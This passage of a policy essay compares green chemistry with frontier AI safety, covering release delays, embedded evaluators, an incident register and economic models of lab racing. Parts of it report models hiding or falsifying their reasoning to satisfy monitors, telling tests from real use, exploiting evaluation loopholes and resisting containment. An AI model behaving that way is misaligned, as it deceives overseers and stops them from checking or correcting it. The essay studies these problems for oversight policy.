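Developers have the most freedom to change a model before pretraining starts, so the delay could lead to a safer design. Or Anthropic could build the same kind of model six weeks later, with better protection against theft. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news, so the delay may cost Anthropic little. But share prices move for many reasons, and investors may expect the delay to be short.

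Some of the companies' staff think the problem is far too large for a short delay to solve. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies, who said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. They described these models as far more powerful than the public ones and difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. They said some models had hidden their reasoning or written a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

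OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. The spokesperson also said Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company.

Two dozen people can't establish what most employees at either company think, especially since worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter. But these two dozen know more about the unreleased models than outsiders do, and neither company denied the main claim in its response. If the account is accurate, the companies are still building first and looking for ways to control the result afterwards, which is the approach green chemistry set out to replace.

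A company can still use a model that it holds back from release. In August, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding, work by AI agents and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic called it one of many exploratory models that it doesn't intend to release. Such a model exposes the public to less risk, but it could still damage the company's own systems or influence later models.

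### Who can check?

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such testing could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Evaluators also need to see how a company trains, monitors and uses its models internally.

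Anthropic began to allow this in October 2026. The company said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given a team from METR employee-like access. Six METR staff now work in its offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require it to redact some sensitive information.

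METR has been willing to disagree with Anthropic, its host. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

The redactions have been a larger problem. METR also examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to tell readers about the removals and to describe the missing evidence in general terms.

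Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full report, and the company refused on December 4. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. Byrne (2026) replied under the same title, asking for a confidential copy by December 11. A confidential copy would keep the information from competitors, so Anthropic would need a different reason to refuse this second request.

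OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In September Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", and on November 16 the company announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research is looking for signs that models undermine their developers' control, and METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

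| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months | Six-week pilot |
| Access | Employee-like | Selected models, training data, records and staff | A few models, selected tests and past records |
| Main limits on publishing | Anthropic can require redactions | OpenAI can request redactions; what employees say needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

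Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models matters most, because those are the models the staff in Mills's report worry about. Transluce will send its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one body outside management will see them. Apollo Research can tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes these terms and welcomes the programme, but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise.

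Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Employees often know about problems that an outsider wouldn't think to look for. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

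### What an AI register would record

Embedded evaluators can see far more than any public register contains, but they work at only a few companies, on terms each company negotiates. The Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) is less detailed, but its figures are standardized, so a campaigner can compare two factories without permission from either.

SB 53 and the EU AI Act already require AI developers to publish some information and report serious incidents. But company reports form a register only if they contain the same measurements. An AI equivalent of the TRI could record the following for each model above a certain capability level, including those a company uses only internally.

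| Entry | What readers could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Date of first internal use and of any release | Whether the company relies on models that the public can't examine |
| Results on standard hazard tests, with safeguards removed | Whether the model itself is more or less dangerous than the last one |
| The same tests with safeguards working | How much of the protection depends on them |
| Hazards reduced before or during training, and how | Whether the developer practised safety by design |
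| Unsanctioned actions per 1,000 hours of use, with the share of use monitored | Whether behaviour is improving, after allowing for greater use |
| Access the company refused and findings it redacted | How far to trust the other entries |

The fourth entry is modeled on the source reduction reports that Congress added to the TRI in 1990. It would also show whether the kind of filtering OpenAI used for gpt-oss was becoming routine.

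An AI register should define hazards by what a model can help someone do, not by a fixed list of test questions, to avoid the TRI's problem of unlisted chemicals. A bare count of incidents would be as crude as the TRI's totals in pounds, since it would equate a deleted file with an attack on a hospital. It would also give companies a reason to monitor less, because incidents that nobody notices don't raise the count. The register should therefore include the share of use that each company monitors.

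Thieves could use full hazard results to work out which model is most worth stealing, so the public version might give broad bands and leave the exact scores to regulators. Anthropic's objection to publishing METR's evidence applies less here, because a band for how dangerous a model is reveals little about how to build one. Embedded evaluators could check the entries against company records, which would address the TRI's reliance on self-reporting. They would need a legal right of access, because under the present agreements a company can still decide what they see.

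## Testing which methods suit AI laboratories

An AI register would apply a method designed for thousands of factories to a handful of companies. Moving other methods from chemistry to AI would involve a similar change of setting, making some harder to use and others easier.

### How the two fields differ

Between 1991 and 2012, 21,550 American factories reported at least one source reduction project. In September 2026, only six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, lists them as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Changing how these companies work would change almost every leading American model.

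If the leading companies agreed to leave out a dangerous ability, another developer might offer it within about a year of when they would have. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) estimates that models with downloadable weights are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the ability.

Chemistry changes much more slowly than AI. A new chemical process often needs more than a decade to reach full scale, and the campaign against bisphenol A in food cans took 13 years to gain momentum. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a programmer half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. Newer models have long since passed that mark. A rule that takes five years to write would apply to systems that did not exist when the work began.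 AI's fast pace would also let developers adopt a cheap improvement within months.

Chemists can test a substance on cells or fish before a factory makes it by the tonne, though regulators have often failed to require this, which is how one harmful bisphenol came to replace another. Unlike molecules, AI models increasingly behave differently when they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues found that models had more commonly begun to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. The Singapore Consensus adds that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations, which may make it hard for people to check that oversight.

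A good test score is weaker evidence of safety in AI than in chemistry, because a model's answers can conceal information it learned in training. But a model can't use information it never learned and can't look up, so an inspector who wants to know whether a model is dangerous should examine its training data as well as its answers.

Chemical waste also costs its maker money, so producing less of it helped make Pfizer's safer process for sertraline cheaper. AI developers have a similar incentive when the harm falls on their customers, and the Singapore Consensus says that doubts about the reliability of AI agents are a barrier to their adoption. But many AI harms fall on outsiders. The Consensus also says that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. If that is right,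 inventing safer designs will achieve less in AI than it did at Pfizer, where savings were a large part of the reason to adopt the new process.

Finally, much factory pollution stays near the factory and falls when the process changes. There are terrible exceptions, including the deaths at Bhopal and the spread of "forever chemicals", but chemists have usually been able to learn from a mistake and try again. But a developer can't recall a model's weights after releasing them. The Singapore Consensus identifies careful filtering of training data as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release. If the harm were a loss of control over AI or an engineered pandemic, there might be no second attempt, so a method that relies on punishing those responsible for the first disaster would come too late.

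### Why firms race when they would rather not

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Working on speed improves its chance of building AGI first and winning an enormous prize, while working on safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down. A catastrophe hurts every firm, whichever one causes it.

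When more firms share the same total resources, each devotes a larger share of its own to speed. AGI then tends to arrive sooner and is more dangerous. Beyond a critical number of firms, reaching AGI has negative value for each firm on average, but they still race.

A small example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose each firm in the race is equally likely to win and adds 10 percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe. The winner gains 100, and every firm, including any that quit the race, loses 100 if there is a catastrophe.

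| Firms racing | Risk of catastrophe | Value to each firm of racing | Value of quitting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 percent | 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 100 = 20 | −10 |
| 3 | 30 percent | 0.7 × 33.3 − 0.3 × 100 = −6.7 | −20 |
| 4 | 40 percent | 0.6 × 25 − 0.4 × 100 = −25 | −30 |

With four firms, each expects to lose 25 by racing and would prefer that nobody built AGI, an outcome worth 0. But a firm that quits alone expects to lose 30, so it stays in. According to the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), this may explain why some AI leaders warn about the technology while investing billions in it. It also gives them a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since a rule that binds everyone lets them slow down without falling behind competitors.

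The critical number of firms also determines whether extra money or computing power makes AGI more or less dangerous. Extra resources always bring AGI closer. Below the critical number, they also make it less dangerous when it arrives, because firms can spend on safety as well as speed, but above it they make it more dangerous. A limit on computing power would therefore delay AGI in either case, but it could reduce the danger in a market with many firms and increase it in a market with few.

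Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that four kinds of policy can help in some circumstances:

- reducing the number of competitors
- regulating their resources
- helping a firm commit credibly to a slower, safer course, since its rivals should then slow down too
- setting up a cautious public developer, which could encourage private firms to be more careful

Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. Relying on this would be risky, because a slightly different model leads to the opposite conclusion about limiting the number.

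### Would fewer laboratories be safer?

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, concluded that competition is usually most dangerous with two rivals. In the paper's model, each rival decides how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, and the risk of catastrophe depends only on the rival with the loosest restrictions.

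Suppose that each extra unit of looseness, *x*, adds the same amount of hazard. Polborn's condition then gives the least reckless outcome that no player would want to abandon:

*x* = *α* × (*N* − 1) × *π* ÷ [*N* × (*N* + *π*)]

Risk of catastrophe = 1 − e raised to the power of −*x*

*N* is the number of players, *π* is the value of winning relative to the harm of a catastrophe, and *α* is how strongly a more powerful technology improves the chance of winning. If *α* is 1 and *π* is 0.5, the risk is 9.5 percent with two players, 9.1 percent with three and 4.2 percent with ten. A single developer takes no risk. Adding rivals beyond two lowers the risk because a small increase in power is then less likely to decide who wins. This result depends on players fearing catastrophe more than they want to win. If *π* is above 1, the risk is higher with three players than with two.

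Merging ten laboratories into three would therefore reduce the risk in the Chicago model and could increase it in Polborn's. Nobody knows which model is closer to the truth, so a regulator has better reason to impose the same limits on every laboratory than to try to choose how many there should be. Polborn also shows that in any stable outcome where players don't randomise, they all have equally loose restrictions, and that the player keenest to win determines which outcomes are stable. If real laboratories behave like this, persuading the most careful one to be more careful will achieve very little.

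### Speed and secrecy

The economist Gan (not Gans, whose model concerns liability) estimates what a common limit might achieve. In Gan's model, three laboratories each choose how much computing power to devote to making models more capable during a "takeoff" period. The period begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

| | Laboratories race | One rule for all |
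|---|---|---|
| Length of takeoff | 18 months | 69 months |
| Risk of catastrophe | 75 percent | 4.1 percent |

The figures for racing are assumptions that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model produces only the figures for the common rule. The figures are useful mainly for comparing policies. For example, making every laboratory devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety, instead of 5 percent, would lower the risk only from 75 to 53.6 percent, because the laboratories would still be racing. The White House accord has the same weakness, because it includes no speed limit and no penalties.

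A laboratory that slows down alone also achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow only part of the way to the pace the rule would set. Gan finds that laboratories would slow to that pace without a rule if each published its capability findings immediately, since none could then get ahead. In practice, they would keep some findings secret, and foreign rivals would read the ones they published.

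These models treat the firms' plans as fixed at the start. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, two firms can watch each other and decide when to stop for good. In one version, the hazard rises as the technology advances, and if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by the time that:

Hazard = *β* + *γ* ÷ 2

*β* is how quickly progress raises the value of a firm's own technology, and *γ* is how strongly being ahead increases its market share. If *β* is 0.3 and *γ* is 0, so that being ahead doesn't affect market share, firms stop when the hazard reaches 0.3. If *γ* is 1 instead, they may continue until it reaches 0.8. Rivalry can therefore lead firms to accept well over twice the hazard, even when they have complete information.

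If each firm learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes, because a firm that stopped would keep losing ground until its rival noticed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), by the same economists, studies firms that can pause and restart. Such firms may keep to a safe pace without government intervention if the danger is high enough, but this becomes harder when they can hide their newest models, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before anyone responds.

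Neighbours can use a register of toxic releases to find out what a factory emits. Outside evaluators placed inside AI companies could provide reliable information about unreleased models, which could also reassure rivals that they can slow down without falling behind, a benefit with no close parallel in chemistry.

### Redirecting the industry from within

In May 2022, before ChatGPT, Ruthenis (2022) made the case for changing the whole industry in *Reshaping the AI Industry*, posted on LessWrong, an online forum for discussing AI risk. Ruthenis called AI research "an almost-optimal engine of apocalypse" because it rewarded papers for improving capability and published most of the results. Ruthenis believed that almost nobody in the field wanted an apocalypse, so it should be possible to align their work with their intentions.

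Ruthenis gave three reasons to try. The most practical was that if someone invented a reliable way to align AI that made training 10 percent more expensive, developers who had never taken safety seriously might not bother to use it. The second was the number of people available. Ruthenis cited an estimate that the field did 49 times as much other research as safety research, so if everyone else spent 2 percent of their time on safety, the amount of safety research would roughly double. The third was that moving work to safety would slow the growth of capability and leave more time to find solutions.

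The proposed methods included reasoning with AI company leaders, offering researchers better jobs, lobbying for laws and changing what academics admire. Ruthenis thought experts who had already heard the arguments would be hard to persuade with new facts, so he suggested changing how much weight they gave to the facts they knew. He also wanted safety research that suited the industry's existing tastes, with clear goals, measurable progress and commercial value. This meant accepting some gains in capability, as long as they came no faster than the same researchers would have made them anyway. He warned against lying and manipulation, and proposed abandoning any plan that would fail if the public learned about it.

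One commenter, John Wentworth, argued that winning over the industry was neither sufficient nor clearly necessary. It would allow more time, but somebody would still have to solve the technical problems before cheaper computing let a hobbyist build a dangerous system. It might be unnecessary because any group able to solve alignment would probably be ahead on capability too. Ruthenis replied that alignment research helps capability more than capability research helps alignment, so the group might not be ahead in time.

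Koen Holtman thought the tone would put people off. He said researchers might agree that long-term risks need more work without believing that disaster is almost certain, and that most would not change careers even if they agreed. Another commenter, trevor, warned that governments want AI for military reasons, and that amateurs who tried to influence policy could draw the attention of powerful people.

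Two comments dealt with incentives. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said machine learning researchers undervalued practical alignment methods, even as a way to make products more useful. He blamed poor marketing, a lack of benchmarks and datasets, the need for human subjects, and the cost of computing. An anonymous commenter said doctoral students needed to publish within a year or two and could not count on doing so in AI safety. Green chemists had faced the same problem before they had their own journals.

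### What has happened since 2022

The practical obstacles have shrunk. There are now many safety benchmarks, though they are often flawed. The three leading conferences accepted 999 safety papers in 2026, so a student can build a career on the subject. Interpretability, which Ruthenis recommended as a field with room for many more people, became the most popular safety topic. The arrival of commercial chatbots contributed more to these changes than a campaign did, but the changes support his advice to work with the industry's incentives.

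The leaders of AI laboratories have also changed what they say in public. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In September, Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Hassabis, Sam Altman and Elon Musk soon supported him, as Fudenberg and Koh describe in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. Critics replied that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies from competition.

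If these statements are sincere, Ruthenis's hardest task, persuading the leaders, is largely complete, yet the companies are still racing. Wentworth was right that persuasion would not be enough, but the race models suggest a different reason from his, which is that leaders who understand the danger may still lack a safe way to act on it alone. According to Fortune (2026), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, believes that the chief executive of each main company "wants to disarm". He said that any who did so alone would quickly lose their position to competitors, and that investors would oust them.

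Russell probably understates what one company can do, since Anthropic's shares rose on the news of its six-week delay. But investors would find a delay of six weeks much easier to accept than the extra four years in Gan's scenario.

### What transfers from chemistry

Most of the methods that changed chemical factories made a safer design cheaper, easier or better for the company's reputation. They should work on the AI hazards that customers notice, but are likely to fail where a company would have to give up valuable AI capabilities or fall behind its competitors.

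Other methods become practical because there are so few leading developers. Outside inspectors could work full time at each one, which would be impossible at 20,000 factories. A government could impose the same limit on every domestic laboratory and check compliance often enough to reassure them all. A single public developer would make up a large part of such a small field, and UChicago Harris says Switzerland is already pursuing something similar. These methods have little or no record in chemistry, so the evidence for them comes mainly from models and a few months of experience with embedded evaluators.

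| Method | When it worked in chemistry | Does AI meet the condition? | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design rules | Chemists had the skills, and the new process saved money | Partly: training on reasons is cheap, but systems without goals give up sales | Developers adopt the cheap rules and keep the dangerous abilities |
| Measures | The count covered solvents and suppliers as well as the final steps | Not yet: tests disagree, and models can recognise them | A model or its developer learns to pass the test |
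| Grants | The new topic was close to what researchers already did (evidence from medicine) | Yes for work on small models, no for new ways to train large ones | The money pays for work that would have happened anyway |
| Publication rules | Unproven: the most promising rule named solvents that reviewers could spot | Yes for academic papers, no for companies that publish their own | Authors change the text and not the research |
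| Disclosure | The public could compare factories, and companies had cheap ways to improve | Not yet: reports aren't standardised | Companies improve the figures without reducing the hazard |
| Restriction | A safer substitute existed, and the rule covered close relatives of the banned substance | Rarely: a slightly different model may have the same ability | Another developer supplies what the rule removed |
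| Liability | Makers could fix the fault and afford the damage (evidence from medical scanners) | Yes for limited harms, no for catastrophes | The payment comes too late or exceeds what the company owns |
| Industry cooperation | Companies shared methods that did not affect what they sold | Yes for safety tests, no for the pace of development | Antitrust law or rivalry limits it to easy subjects |
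| Resident inspectors | Not practical at thousands of sites | Yes: a few teams could cover the leading laboratories | Companies restrict what inspectors see or publish |
| A common limit on speed | No close equivalent | Partly: few companies must comply, but they can hide internal models | Secret work, or foreign developers who ignore the limit |
| A cautious public developer | Closest case: wartime rubber, when the government also paid for factories and bought the product | Only if a government pays for training at the frontier | The public developer joins the race |
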